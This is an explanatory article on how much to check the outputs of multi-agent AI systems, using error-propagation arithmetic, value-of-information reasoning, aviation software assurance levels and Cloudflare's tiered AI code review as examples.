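# Matching Verification Effort to the Cost of Error in Multi-Agent AI Systems

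## Multi-agent systems, checks and the cost of a mistake

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that divide a task and build on one another's results. Each agent is a language model that works in steps, often with tools such as a search engine, and passes its output to other agents or to a person. Developers use these systems to write software, analyse companies, serve customers and draft scientific papers. The agents write faster than people can read, so anyone who wants to rely on the result has to decide which parts to check and how thoroughly. Matching verification effort to the cost of error means checking outputs more thoroughly when their mistakes would do more harm.

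In automated scientific research, the means of checking already lag behind the output. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed systems that carry out such research, mostly in computing. Of the 24 runnable systems in their sample, 83 percent had public code, but only 38 percent provided the random seeds or execution traces an outsider would need to reproduce a run.

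### How a team of agents divides its work

Suppose a clinic wants a report on a drug and gives the job to a team of agents. A coordinating agent, usually called the orchestrator, splits the task among three workers. One traces the drug's regulatory history, another reads the official prescribing information, and a third reads the clinical trials. Each returns an output, which is the unit that someone may later check. In general, an output can be a statement, an answer, a code change or a proposed action. A writing agent turns the workers' notes into a draft, and a summary agent condenses the draft into one page. The summary agent never opens the prescribing information. It takes the dose from the draft, and the writing agent took it from a worker's notes.

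Some teams have checks built into this flow. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a system that tests how much a published empirical finding depends on its authors' choices of method. One agent lists alternative choices, a second scores each against a fixed rubric, a third writes the script that runs them, and a fourth reviews the script against the data. The orchestrator passes files between agents and enforces the gates between them, and no agent checks its own work. Other teams send their workers' outputs straight into the result without such gates.

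### How errors travel

A long chain of steps can be unreliable even when each step is usually right. Suppose a task has five steps, each step is right 90 percent of the time, errors are independent, and any error spoils the result. The chance of a correct result is then 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. With ten steps, it falls to about 35 percent. Under the same assumptions, if each of n steps goes wrong with probability p, the task fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

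*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) states these assumptions and adds a hub, a central agent that catches a share d of the errors. Each step then leaves an uncaught error with probability p(1 − d), and a process of n steps fails with probability 1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ. In the five-step example, a hub that catches half the errors raises the chance of a sound result from 59 to 77 percent.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and six task sets that included financial analysis, web browsing and software repair. They kept prompts and tools the same across structures and gave the teams and single agents matched computing budgets.

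| Structure | How the agents connect | Tasks solved | Turns of reasoning | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Workers never communicate; their outputs are joined without comparison | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | All agents exchange messages and seek agreement | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | An orchestrator delegates work and combines the results | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
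| Hybrid | An orchestrator, plus some direct exchange between workers | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The last column gives error amplification, which the current paper defines as an estimate from the logs of how much extra work coordination failures cause. Kim and Liu (2026), in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a blog post on an earlier edition of the study, describe it more broadly as the rate at which one agent's mistake propagates to the final result. The number cannot be a ratio of failure rates, because single agents failed on 53 percent of the tasks and no team could have failed even twice as often, let alone 17 times. Kim and colleagues put that ratio at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Their overall success rates imply 1.18 for independent teams and almost exactly 1 for centralized ones. In their regression, error amplification had no significant effect on performance once the other measures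 of coordination were in the model.

Teams with an orchestrator failed somewhat less often than teams in which nobody compared the workers' outputs, on 54 percent of tasks against 63 percent. These figures are averages over very different kinds of work. Compared with a single agent, teams with an orchestrator solved 81 percent more of the financial tasks, where workers could research separate questions in parallel, but only about half as many of the planning tasks, where every move depended on the one before.

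Adding an orchestrator does not by itself catch errors either. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested a centralized team on simulated customer-service conversations. The orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent read and changed the database, and a third gave advice on company policy when asked. The team scored on average 28 percentage points below a single agent and did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database. It was at a disadvantage because its orchestrator planned without seeing the specifications of the database tools. But its design also lacked a real checkpoint, since the database agent could not refuse orders.

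### Why the arithmetic is only a rough guide

The five-step calculation treats mistakes as independent, but often they are not. Yao, Song and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?* that agent workflows commonly treat each output as reliable and, given the steps it builds on, independent of the others. This assumption frequently fails when the agents run. Errors may be correlated, for example, because two workers read the same faulty page or two copies of one model share a misconception.

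Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how much the location of an error matters. They planted false facts in six kinds of agent workflow, built on three open Qwen models, and asked questions whose answers require facts from several Wikipedia articles. A false fact in the input shared by all the agents cut accuracy by 16 to 27 points, depending on the model, while one at a single agent cut it by about 2 to 4 points. The arithmetic doesn't account for one bad source misleading every agent at once, and it counts every local mistake as fatal when the other agents can often cope with it. The models were fairly small and tested on one set of questions, so the exact figures may not carry over to stronger systems, but the gap is wide enough that errors in shared input probably still do more damage there.

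Later agents may also correct earlier agents' errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) passed answers along chains of three models, each of which revised the text so far. A score for unsupported content fell from 0.42 after the first model to 0.27 after the third, while factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. However, the paper's averages for each model match its averages for each position in the chain, which implies that GPT-5.3 always wrote first and Llama 3 always wrote last. The drop in unsupported content may therefore reflect a difference between these two models, which the experiment cannot separate from any effect of the chain.

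How quickly errors spread also depends on how the agents are connected. In the simulations and experiments of *From Spark to Fire* (2026), errors spread quickly through a whole team when its agents were densely connected or all communicated through a hub. An orchestrator is such a hub, so it is a good place to catch mistakes, but any mistake missed there reaches the whole team.

### Verifiers and ground truth

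A verifier is a model, program or person that judges whether an output is right without having produced it. Ground truth is an independent way to establish the right answer, such as a test suite for code, a proof checker for mathematics or an authoritative record for a fact. If a second language model reads the drug report and finds the dose plausible, it is a verifier, but the ground truth is still the prescribing information.

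Some verifiers are much more reliable than others. Ding and colleagues rank formal proof checkers highest, followed by executable tests and physical measurements, then human judgment, weak indirect signals and a model's opinion. They cite the finding, from work on the chemistry agent ChemCrow, that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when evaluating its own output.

An imperfect verifier can accept a wrong output, which is a false accept, or reject a right one, which is a false reject. For example, if a team produced 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrong, and its verifier rejected 80 percent of the wrong claims and 5 percent of the right ones, there would be 20 false accepts and 45 false rejects. More than a third of the verifier's 125 rejections would be false, because there are so many more right claims than wrong ones that even 5 percent of them is a substantial number.

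### What a check costs

The most visible cost is computation. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers usually charge by the token. Every additional model that reads an output and every message between agents therefore adds to the bill. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, a centralized team needed almost four times as many turns of reasoning as a single agent. When Yang and Shi removed the limit on their team's spending, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times the typical number of tokens. These figures cover all coordination, not just checking, but a check by another agent is a form of coordination and adds the same kind of expense.

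Checks also take time and may delay later steps. A slow or resource-intensive procedure can also cause new failures. Yang and Shi found that their team replaced other kinds of failure with running out of budget and failing to act.

False alarms do a different kind of harm, because somebody has to deal with each one. In the system described in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, reviews produced five findings severe enough to make the results untrustworthy and around 40 major ones, and the rules required a fix or a written rebuttal for every one before the system reported a result. That rule is probably sensible for a scientific claim but would be absurd for a trivial one. When the question goes to a person, the check uses human attention, which does not grow with the number of agents, so a reviewer who spends time on false alarms has less left for claims that could hurt someone.

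Where the effort goes also matters. Yu and colleagues compared giving retrieved evidence to every agent in a team with giving it only to one agent, picked by their model of how errors spread. The selective version used 55 to 60 percent as many tokens. Its accuracy was 2 points lower on one of the three models tested, 4 points higher on another, and more than 2 points lower on the third. The experiment makes it plausible that uniform effort wastes a good deal, although it tested supplying evidence rather than checking outputs.

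### Three ways to check without a simple lookup

When an output can't be checked quickly against a test or record, designers mainly use three methods. The first is consensus acceptance, which means accepting an output because enough agents reached it independently. For example, a system might ask five agents the same question and accept any answer that at least four give.

A verifier panel consists of several verifiers that judge the same output and a fixed rule for combining their verdicts. The rule might require a simple majority or let a single objection block the output.

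In a debate, agents argue for different answers or criticise each other's answers, and then a judge or a vote decides. The judge may be a model or a person, and can use the arguments as well as the answers.

### Three claims from one report

Three of the many claims in the finished drug report need quite different treatment. They differ partly in their stakes (L), meaning the loss if a wrong output is accepted and used, and partly in whether any ground truth exists.

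Claim A gives the year regulators approved the drug. An error would slightly embarrass the authors but would not change any treatment. A public record would settle the question, but checking it may not be worth the effort.

Claim B gives the maximum dose. A figure that is too high could injure a patient. The draft and the summary both take the figure from one worker's notes, so a single false accept would put the error in both. The right figure is in the official prescribing information, so a verifier with access to the current edition can compare the two numbers. A second agent that only rereads the first worker's notes would miss the error.

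Claim C is that the drug is worth giving to patients with mild cases. Many treatment decisions may depend on it, but experts who have read the same trials disagree because they weigh the small benefit against the side effects differently. A verifier can still find a misquoted trial or a missing side effect in the argument for C, but no record settles whether C is correct.

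## When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when the losses it prevents, on average, exceed its total cost. The answer seems obvious without arithmetic for the maximum dose and the approval year in the drug report. Arithmetic helps with the many claims in between, and the result depends heavily on the verifier's own mistakes.

### The value of one check

Let p be the chance that an output is wrong and L the loss if someone uses it anyway. Without a check, the expected loss is p·L. A verifier that catches a share d of wrong outputs reduces this by p·d·L, but it also turns away a share f of the right ones. If each false reject costs R, perhaps because somebody has to reopen the source and finds nothing amiss, false rejects add (1 − p)·f·R. The check also has a price c, which the team pays whether or not it finds anything. The net value of the check is therefore

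G = p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·R − c

and the check pays if G is above zero. L should be the loss that the check really avoids, so if correcting a wrong output takes work, the cost of that work comes off L.

Suppose 5 percent of the team's claims are wrong. A verifier catches 80 percent of the wrong claims, rejects 10 percent of the right ones and costs five cents per claim. Each false reject costs a dollar. If an error in claim A, the approval year, would cost $2, the check prevents 0.05 × 0.8 × $2 = $0.08 of losses. False rejects cost 0.95 × 0.1 × $1 = $0.095, so checking A would lose $0.015 even if the verifier were free. With the verifier's fee included, G = 0.08 − 0.095 − 0.05 = −$0.065, so the team should not check A.

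For claim B, the maximum dose, suppose L is $5,000. The costs are still 14.5 cents, but the check now prevents $200 of expected losses, so G is about $200. The break-even stake is 0.145 / 0.04, or about $3.63. If a person charged $20 for a check with the same error rates, the break-even stake would rise to about $500.

The formula cannot settle claim C, the recommendation for patients with mild cases, because d has no clear meaning where there is no ground truth.

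### A second check on the same claim

Suppose the verifier accepts the dose. Out of 1,000 similar claims, 50 would be wrong and 950 right. The verifier would accept 10 of the wrong claims and 855 of the right ones, so the chance that an accepted claim is wrong is 10 in 865, or about 1.2 percent. A second, independent check with the same error rates would prevent about $46.24 of expected losses and cost about 15 cents, which still leaves a net gain of about $46.

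If every check accepts the claim, a third check is worth about $10, a fourth about $2 and a fifth 36 cents, while a sixth loses money. These figures assume that the verifiers err independently, which similar models may not do. A later section explains Wald's sequential test, which turns this kind of updating into a rule for when to stop checking.

### Where the rule comes from

Ronald Howard of Stanford introduced information value theory in 1966. Probability Management's *The Value of Information in War* describes the value of information as the expected gain from the better decisions it allows. In its example, a day has a 10 percent chance of heavy rain, which would ruin a $500 suit, so going without an umbrella has an expected cost of $50. Without a forecast, a $20 umbrella is worth buying. With a perfect forecast, you would buy it only if it was going to rain, at an average cost of $2,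 so the forecast is worth $18.

Howard's theory also limits the value of any check to the expected loss p·L, which a perfect verifier would prevent entirely. That loss is ten cents for claim A and $250 for claim B, so a check on A that costs more than ten cents is not worth running.

A verdict also has no value unless it can change what someone does. If the verifier rejects the approval year, the chance that the year is wrong rises from 5 percent to about 30 percent. Publishing it anyway would cost about 59 cents on average, while holding it back would cost about 70 cents. The team would do better to publish the year whatever the verdict, so it has no reason to pay for the check.

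Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) concerns programs that sort inputs into classes and may decline to classify a difficult one. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, such a program minimizes the combined cost of errors and refusals by abstaining when its expected loss on a case exceeds the cost of abstaining. For a team of agents, abstaining means escalating the output to a stronger, more expensive check. If a person always judges the dose correctly and charges $20, the team should ask that person whenever the chance of error exceeds $20 / $5,000, or 0.4 percent. After one check accepts the claim, the chance of error is 1.2 percent, so the team should ask the person. After two independent checks accept it, the chance is 0.26 percent, and the team can use the claim.

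*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) starts from the principle that a decision-maker should choose the action with the lowest expected cost, even if that action doesn't match the most probable answer. When the verifier rejects the dose, the dose still has a 70 percent chance of being right. But publishing it would cost about $1,480 on average, while holding it back would cost 70 cents, so the team should hold it back.

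The costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, approving a fraudulent transaction costs the bank the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns it 2 percent of the amount. If the bank refuses a transaction, it gains $20 if the transaction is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is legitimate. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 transaction when the chance of fraud is above about 4 percent, but a $50 transaction only when the chance is above about 23 percent.

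Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A well-known set of German credit data came with a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one. The two costs should be equal, because the bank lends nothing in either case and its cash flow is the same. A team can make the same mistake with a rejected dose. If it deletes the figure, the reader goes without a dose whether the figure was right or wrong, so that inconvenience must be included in R and also subtracted from L.

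W. Edwards Deming applied similar reasoning to factory parts in *Out of the Crisis* (1986). SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains his all-or-none rule, under which a factory inspects every part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one divided by the cost of repairing a product that contains a bad one, and otherwise inspects none. One television maker spent 30 cents testing each circuit, and a bad circuit cost $30 to repair later, so testing was worthwhile only if more than 1 percent of circuits were bad. Only 0.015 percent were, so the company lost nearly 30 cents on each circuit it tested, or $17.76 on a television with 60 of them.

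Sampling part of a uniform batch saves nothing overall, because if checking one item is worthwhile, so is checking the rest. Occasional inspection is still useful under Deming's rule because it shows whether the error rate has changed.

Deming's rule is the special case of the formula in which the verifier makes no mistakes (d is 100 percent and f is zero). A check is then worthwhile when p exceeds c/L. For the approval year, that threshold is 2.5 percent, below the 5 percent error rate, so under Deming's rule the team would check claim A, but the check is not worthwhile once false rejects are counted. Deming also assumes a final test that stops every product containing a bad part. A report from a team of agents may have no such test, and L must then include the harm to whoever relies on the report.

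### Choosing among checks on a fixed budget

When money or attention is short, the team can't run every check with a positive G. Suppose a reviewer has one hour. One check would take the full hour and prevent an expected $600 of losses. Three others would take 20 minutes each and prevent $400, $300 and $250. Ranking the checks by loss prevented per minute would select the three shorter ones and save $950, compared with $600 from picking the check that prevents the largest loss.

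If a check the reviewer runs prevents less loss per minute than one they skip, moving time to the skipped check reduces the total loss. Ranking checks this way can fail when a check is too long for the time left, and the reviewer then has to compare combinations of checks. The minutes for each check should include time spent on false alarms, which comes out of the same hour. When time is tight, a check has to do more than break even. In this example, a new 20-minute check would have to prevent more than $250 of losses to replace the weakest of the three.

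### Why most alarms about rare errors are false

If only 10 of the 1,000 claims in the earlier example were wrong instead of 100, the same verifier would raise 8 true alarms and about 50 false ones, compared with 80 and 45 before. In general, the share of alarms that are real is p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f). As p falls, the number of true alarms drops while the number of false ones barely changes.

Fabricated references in scientific papers are a practical case. GPTZero, a company that detects AI-generated text, found them in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,526 references for comparing programs that look for such errors. Of these, 1,036 are genuine, and the rest have faults ranging from invented papers to swapped authors. The benchmark covers only bibliographic details,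 not whether a cited paper supports the claim made for it.

The rates below come from 1,119 references, more than half of them bad. The fourth column shows what share of alarms would be real in a pile of submissions where 2 percent of references are bad.

| Verifier | Bad references caught (d) | Good references flagged (f) | Alarms that are real at a 2% error rate | Estimated price per 1,000 references |
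|---|---|---|---|---|
| bibtex-updater (rule-based) | 82.0% | 5.1% | 24.8% | $0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16.3% | at least $3.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.6% | 15.4% | 10.7% | $5.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10.4% | $3.00 |
| Identifier lookup only (rule-based) | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9.4% | $0.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4.0% | $1.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 2.6% | $0.25 |

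Opus 4.7 caught nine in ten bad references, but at this error rate, 90 percent of its alarms would be false. Nobody knows the true rate well, because published audits mostly count affected papers, and the share of individual references that are bad must be lower than the share of papers affected. If 0.5 percent of references were bad, only 2.9 percent of Opus 4.7's alarms would be real, compared with about 72 percent if 30 percent were bad, as in a queue of already suspicious papers.

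The prices are estimates based on list prices and assumed text lengths. The rule-based tools query databases without calling a language model, and their cost rounds to zero. A single call to a language model costs between $0.17 and $5.00 per thousand references, depending on the model, and letting a model use tools raises the estimate to as much as $13.25.

This gap is large in relative terms but matters much less than the false alarms. For 10,000 references, 200 of them bad, Sonnet 4.6 would cost about $30 and catch about 19 more bad references than bibtex-updater. It would also raise about 1,080 more false alarms. If each false alarm takes a dollar's worth of someone's time, each additional bad reference caught costs about $58, and Sonnet is the better choice only if missing one costs more than that. DeepSeek-V3.2 would cost $2.50 and raise nearly 6,900 false alarms.

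The comparison probably flatters bibtex-updater. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger developed it alongside the benchmark, and they treat its score as an upper bound.

Giving the models tools did not solve the problem. When GPT-5.1 could search bibliographic databases, it caught 97 percent of the bad references but also flagged 48 percent of the good ones. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database lacked an entry for it, and real papers are often missing from at least one database.

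A two-stage arrangement worked much better. In it, bibtex-updater checked every reference, and Sonnet 4.6, which could use tools, checked only the fifth that bibtex-updater could not settle. Together they caught 99 percent of the bad references and flagged 3.7 percent of the good ones. If 2 percent of references were bad, about 35 percent of those flagged would actually be bad, although this result also depends on bibtex-updater and so is probably optimistic.

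### When the estimates are wrong

Elkan notes in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001) that nobody knows the costs or the probabilities for a new case, so both have to be estimated. The damage from a bad estimate depends on how far the claim is from break-even. If the true error rate is 0.5 percent instead of 5 percent, checking the dose is still worth about $20. An error rate of 10 percent would make checking the approval year worthwhile, but the gain would be only two cents.

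A clean record is weak evidence that p is zero. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) recommends Laplace's rule of succession for suppliers with few or no known failures. If every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, the chance that the next delivery is bad after n good ones and no bad ones is 1/(n + 2). An agent whose first 50 claims were all correct would therefore have an estimated error rate of about 2 percent. At that rate, a check on the dose is worth about $77.

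Overestimating d is more dangerous, because it makes an accepted claim look safer than it is. Suppose the team believes that its verifier catches 80 percent of wrong doses when it catches only 20 percent, perhaps because it rereads the same faulty notes. After an accept, the team would estimate the remaining expected loss at about $58 when it is actually about $223, and might skip a second check that it needs.

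The false-reject rate can change even when a team changes nothing in its system. On the same HALLMARK references, Opus 4.7 flagged 7.2 percent of the good entries in May 2026 and 15.4 percent in September. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger attribute such shifts to changes in the hosted services through which they reached the models. Rewording the prompt changed a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. The age of the references also mattered. GPT-5.1 flagged 76 percent of the good references from 2024 and 2025, compared with 41 percent of those to older papers. Many of the newer papers were published after its training data ended. A team therefore has to measure f on its own material and remeasure it from time to time.

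The choice of verifier can depend on what counts as an error. If a reference cites a real paper but names the wrong conference, some people would call it fabricated and others would call it a slip. When the benchmark counted flags on such references as false positives, bibtex-updater alone ranked above the two-stage arrangement.

Underestimating L generally costs more than overestimating it. Checking a trivial claim as if it were a dose wastes 6.5 cents, while treating a dose as trivial forgoes about $200. If only one in a thousand claims that look like A is really as costly as B, the average stake is about $7, and checking all of them pays. This asymmetry favours checking a claim when its stakes are unclear. The next section covers how a system can estimate L in advance.

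### Losses that nobody can price

Many losses are hard to express in dollars. Baudin accepts the logic of Deming's rule but points out that the cost of accepting a defective part is mostly damage to a company's reputation, which is hard to quantify. Putting a dollar figure on a patient's injury is even harder, and some people would object to trying.

This objection is weaker than it seems when the decision is whether to check at all. The costs need not be in money, and Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness as alternatives. The team also doesn't need an exact value. The dose is worth checking if a wrong one costs more than $3.63, and the team can tell that it does without deciding whether the cost is $5,000 or $5 million.

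A team can also sort claims into ordered tiers and assign each tier a kind of check. To do this, the team only has to judge that a wrong dose is worse than a wrong date. A hard limit requires even less judgment. The clinic could require a verifier to compare every dose with the current prescribing information before it leaves the system, however much effort the check takes. *HALLMARK* gives similarly coarse guidance. It favours verifiers that raise few false alarms when errors are rare and reviewers are busy, and verifiers that miss few errors when errors are common or a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

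The reply is weaker when the team has to decide how much checking is enough. Any limit on checking implies a dollar value for an error, even if nobody has written one down. Suppose two independent verifiers accept a dose, and the clinic then declines a $20 human review that would catch any error. The remaining chance of error is about 0.26 percent, so the clinic is acting as if a wrong dose cost less than about $7,700. If its doctors think the true cost is much higher, the clinic is checking too little.

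## How systems sort outputs by what an error would cost

The value of a check depends on the loss L, so a system needs at least a rough estimate of L before it does any checking. Estimating L separately for every output would often take more work than the check itself, so designers sort outputs into tiers using a few features that are quick to identify, and give each tier its own amount of checking. The tiers reflect how bad an error would be. How likely an error is also matters, and a later section covers choosing checks on that basis.

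### What makes an error costly

The most obvious feature is the size of the possible harm. A wrong maximum dose can do much more harm than a wrong approval year. The harm also grows with the number of people affected. A wrong dose in one patient's notes endangers that patient, but the same error in a report that a whole clinic follows endangers every patient there who takes the drug.

Reversibility matters because if someone can undo a mistake, its consequences are limited to the work of repairing it and any harm done in the meantime. A person can correct an email an agent has drafted, but not one it has sent. GitLab, which makes software for storing and reviewing code, advises teams to keep changes small partly because small changes are safer to roll back.

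Errors also have worse consequences the longer they go unnoticed. In GitLab's example, breaking a coding rule takes seconds to fix if a tool catches it while the programmer is typing. If it isn't caught until review, it causes an interruption and another round of review. A pharmacist might query a tenfold overdose the same day, whereas a slightly high dose could do harm for months before anyone suspected the report.

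The last feature is how many later steps depend on the output. This matters because, as Yu and colleagues found, an error that reaches every agent does more damage. A system can often count these dependencies with little computation because its logs record which outputs went to which agents.

It is safer to start from the worst plausible harm and use the other features to adjust the result than to add up points for all five. Under a points system, a permanent typo that thousands of people read would score highly on reach and irreversibility, even though a typo usually does little harm.

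### The five levels of aircraft software

Aviation has sorted software by the consequences of failure since 1982, when the first edition of the DO-178 standard divided it into critical, essential and nonessential categories. RTCA, a US aviation standards body, issued the current edition, DO-178C, in 2011. *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes the standard as an acceptable way, but not the only way, to show that software meets airworthiness rules.

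Engineers sort the software before anyone verifies it. They work out how a function's failure would affect the aircraft and the people on board, and the severity of that effect sets the minimum level. According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), the level reflects the most severe failure possible. The manufacturer then has to meet every objective for that level. An objective is a result that the manufacturer must show evidence for, such as tests that cover all the requirements.

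| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Example | Objectives | Of which verification | Needing an independent checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many deaths and loss of the aircraft | Fly-by-wire controls | 71 | 43 | 30 |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Fuel management | 69 | 41 | 18 |
| C | Discomfort, possibly injuries | Radio contact with air traffic control | 62 | 34 | 5 |
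| D | Some inconvenience | Flight data recorder | 26 | 9 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | Passenger entertainment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Beyond Tradition* (Ribeiro, Silva and Aguiar, 2023) gives the numbers of objectives and verification objectives. The last column, from Ansys' *What is DO-178C?*, counts the objectives that someone other than the author must verify. Rapita Systems, which like Ansys sells tools for this work, gives 33, 21, 8 and 5 for levels A to D. Each figure is three higher than Ansys', probably because the two companies count a few objectives differently. The examples are from AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?*, which describes the previous edition. The FAA treats that edition's levels as consistent with the current ones.

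The number of verification objectives rises most between levels D and C, from 9 to 34. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but 12 more of its objectives need an independent checker. These counts are only a rough guide to effort, since one objective can take far more work than another.

The tests also become more demanding. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) lists how much of a program's logic they must exercise at levels C, B and A. Level D has no such requirement. Suppose a program sounds an alarm if the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. Level C requires tests that run every statement, and for this rule one test in which the alarm sounds is enough. Level B also requires a test in which the alarm stays silent. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the result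 on its own, which takes at least three tests: low with the gear up, low with the gear down, and high with the gear up.

Level E software is exempt from all of this, so wrongly rating a dangerous program E would remove every check that the standard requires. Developers therefore have to justify an E rating to the certification authority, according to Umer. Parts of one system can have different levels, but AdaCore says developers must show that the parts do not interfere with one another. The FAA also requires manufacturers to upgrade old software before reusing it in a role that needs a higher level than the one it was developed to.

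Teams of agents need similar rules, because the same claim can have different stakes in different places. A wrong approval year is harmless in a background paragraph. But another agent might use the year to estimate when cheaper copies of the drug will arrive, and the clinic might sign a supply contract based on that estimate. The system should then check the year as carefully as the contract. If it assigns each claim a tier only once, it will still check the year only lightly.

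Aircraft makers can study each function by hand because they know what the functions are long before the aircraft flies. A team of agents may produce thousands of outputs a day, many of a kind nobody listed in advance, so most of the sorting has to be automatic.

### Cloudflare's three tiers

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes how the internet infrastructure company automates this sorting. Its agents review merge requests, which are proposed changes to shared code.

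A short program, which the post gives in simplified form, sorts each change before any model reads it. It counts the lines added and removed and the files touched. A change gets the full review if it touches a security-sensitive file, more than 20 files, or more than 100 lines. Of the remaining changes, those of up to 10 lines are trivial and the rest are lite.

| Tier | Agents | Review runs in 30 days | Average cost per run |
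|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 2: a coordinator and a general code reviewer | 24,529 | $0.20 |
| Lite | 4, including a coordinator and reviewers for code quality and documentation | 27,558 | $0.67 |
| Full | 7 or more: a coordinator and all the specialists, including security, performance and release | 78,611 | $1.68 |

The tiers also differ in the models they use. The coordinator merges the reviewers' findings, discards those it judges false or speculative, and decides whether to approve the change. It normally runs on a top model, Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4, but uses the cheaper Claude Sonnet for trivial changes. Reviewers for code quality, security and performance use Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, while Kimi K2.5 handles lighter reading, such as documentation.

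Cloudflare gives even a one-line change its full review if the change touches a security-sensitive file. Files count as security-sensitive if they handle logins or encryption, or if their path sounds even remotely related to security. The company says it would rather spend a bit more on tokens than risk missing a vulnerability.

In Cloudflare's system, reviewers label each finding as a suggestion, a warning or critical. A finding is critical if it would cause an outage or an attacker could exploit it. A single critical finding blocks the change, as does any other risk to the safety of the live service. If several warnings together suggest a pattern of risk, the system withdraws any approval it gave earlier. A single warning in an otherwise clean change does not prevent approval, a bias that Cloudflare says is deliberate. A human reviewer can force an approval by writing "break glass" in a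 comment, for example to ship an urgent repair, and the system records each use.

The company reported all the results itself. Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system ran 131,246 reviews on 48,095 merge requests. There were more reviews than merge requests because the system reviews a change again when the engineer revises it. The median review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds, and the average cost was $1.19. Engineers used the bypass 288 times, on 0.6 percent of merge requests.

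The full tier handled 60 percent of the runs and accounted for about 85 percent of the spending. If every run had cost as much as the average full review, the month's bill would have been about $219,600 instead of $155,400. The tiers saved perhaps 29 percent, and probably less, since a full review of a small change should cost less than one of a large change.

Cloudflare reports no measure of how many bugs the lighter tiers missed, so it is unclear whether the saving was worth it. A full review of a trivial change would cost at most about $1.48 more. If it caught one extra bug in every thousand such changes, it would pay for itself whenever that bug cost more than about $1,480, ignoring false alarms. The low bypass rate doesn't show how many bugs were missed, because engineers don't need a bypass when the system approves a bad change. It is also weak evidence that false rejects are rare,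 since an engineer can clear a finding by replying "won't fix".

The counts of findings are only slightly more informative. Cloudflare's agents produced 159,103 findings, about 1.2 per run, but the company does not report what share were real. Its table shows that 8.6 percent of the code quality reviewer's findings were critical, which contradicts its statement that the security reviewer had the highest proportion, at 4 percent. The code quality reviewer produced 87 percent of the critical findings in the table and also runs in the lite tier. This is mildly reassuring about that tier, but it depends on labels that nobody outside the company has checked.

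GitLab likewise recommends matching the depth of review to the risk of a change, and contrasts a documentation edit with a change to access-control code. Its example is an unnamed infrastructure company that is almost certainly Cloudflare, since its system has the same specialists, coordinator, tiers and "break glass" override. The example is therefore not independent evidence that the approach works.

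### How the sorting can go wrong

The size of a code change is a poor guide to how much harm an error in it could do. A one-line change can raise the dose limit in a hospital's software from 40 milligrams to 400, while a thousand-line change may only rename a variable. Cloudflare's rule would assign at least seven agents to the rename and two to the dose limit, unless the file's path suggested security. The rule also doesn't account for how much other software depends on the changed code. A few lines can alter an interface that several other programs use, and Cloudflare concedes that its reviewers cannot confirm that engineers have updated all of those programs.

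One of the same system's specialists sorts changes by kind to decide which are important enough to require new instructions for coding agents. It rates a switch to a different testing tool as highly important and an adjustment to a page's styling as unimportant, however many lines each takes. A similar classification could probably help set the depth of review.

Thresholds cause another problem, because adding one line to a ten-line change raises the number of agents from two to four. A sharp boundary does little harm if it sits where the fuller check is only just worthwhile, because putting a borderline case on the wrong side then makes almost no difference. A threshold based on line count may not sit there, because the harm an error would do doesn't rise steadily with the length of the change.

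Authors can also stay below a threshold deliberately. To avoid the security specialist, someone could split a 110-line change into eleven ten-line changes. The eleven reviews would cost about $2.20, more than one average full review, and no reviewer would receive the whole change at once. This can also happen without bad intent, because following GitLab's advice to keep changes small moves work into the lighter tiers of any system that sorts by size. Adding up related changes before applying the thresholds would remove much of the problem.

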